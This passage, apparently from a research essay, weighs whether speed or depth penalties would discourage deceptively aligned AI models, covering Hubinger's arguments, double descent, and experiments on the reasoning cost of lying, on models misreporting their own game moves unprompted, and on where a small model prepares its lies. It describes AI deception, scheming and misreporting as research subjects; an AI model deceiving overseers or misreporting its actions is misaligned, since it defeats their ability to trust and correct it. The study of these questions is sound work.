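In a blind search for an algorithm, each extra bit of program length doubles the work. Finding a 40-bit algorithm that runs in 2^10 steps therefore takes about 2^50 steps, while finding a 20-bit algorithm that runs in 2^20 steps takes only about 2^40. A model under a speed penalty would do better to search for the 20-bit algorithm, even though it runs about a thousand times more slowly. If simple algorithms are more likely to be deceptive, the penalty makes the model more likely to select a deceptive one.

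Hubinger acknowledges that a length penalty has a similar problem, because the simplest search procedure may not look for the simplest algorithms. The anonymous post expresses some doubt about his earlier proof that the smallest circuit for a set of tasks can be deceptive.

### Would developers accept the penalty?

Hubinger's main practical objection is that slower models may be more capable. Developers build larger networks because the extra computation improves results. He also cites double descent, in which a network's performance on new data improves with size, then gets worse, then improves again. The low point comes at about the smallest size that can fit the training data perfectly, so choosing the smallest network that fits the data would be a poor way to get a capable model.

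This is weak evidence against penalizing time. Another comment under the essay points out that double descent experiments vary the width of a network, which hardly changes how long it takes to run. Carlsmith reports Rohin Shah's objection that current models don't fit their training data perfectly. Hubinger himself notes that networks with very different ratios of width to depth perform about equally well, so developers could probably penalize depth without losing much performance. But a depth penalty would also do little to discourage lookup tables and scheming that runs in parallel.

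He nevertheless thinks that moving towards speed would probably make models somewhat safer, though he doubts that it would be enough on its own.

### Experiments on the cost of lying

No published experiment appears to have measured how much computation deceptive alignment requires. Several experiments from 2025 and 2026 measure a related quantity, the extra work a model does when it lies.

In *Reasoning-Token Spikes Under Prompted Untruthful Responses in Large Language Models*, Morales, Dominik and colleagues (2026) gave three models 210 multiple-choice questions and told each model to play a truth-teller, a liar or someone indifferent to the truth. The table shows how much reasoning the models typically wrote in each role, relative to the truth-teller. For Gemma, it covers only the answers that included reasoning.

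| Model | Liar | Indifferent to truth |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-e4b | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 2.0 | 2.1 |
| Qwen-3.5-9b | 3.1 | 4.0 |

Lying took more reasoning, but so did ignoring the truth, which does not require hiding anything. The models may have used the extra reasoning to interpret an unusual role or reconcile it with their training to be honest. The results are also weak evidence about a deceptively aligned model, which would usually answer truthfully in training and would need extra reasoning only to decide to answer that way.

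In *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?*, Taylor and Bergen (2025) had 18 models play simple games in which a model chose a move and sent the other player a message. They did not tell the models to lie. The four models that wrote out their reasoning all wrote significantly more before misreporting their own move. However, models that did better on separate reasoning tests tended to misreport more often, so the extra reasoning did not stop capable models from misreporting.

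Limiting reasoning could even make models less honest. In *Think Before You Lie*, Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2026) gave models dilemmas in which honesty meant losing something, such as a raise. Models that had to answer at once preferred the honest option in about 80 per cent of cases. They were more likely to choose it if they reasoned first, and longer reasoning generally increased the effect. Rewording the question also reversed deceptive answers more often than honest ones.

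A model can also do the extra work of lying without taking more time. *Can LLMs Lie?* (Huan, Prabhudesai et al., 2025) studied Llama-3.1-8B, a small language model, as it answered factual questions falsely on request. The model began preparing its lies while processing the formatting tokens between the question and the answer. Disabling parts of roughly the first 15 layers at those tokens often made it tell the truth, and the researchers did not find the same pattern when it answered honestly. The model processes those tokens in every conversation, so this work would not have increased a penalty on total computation.
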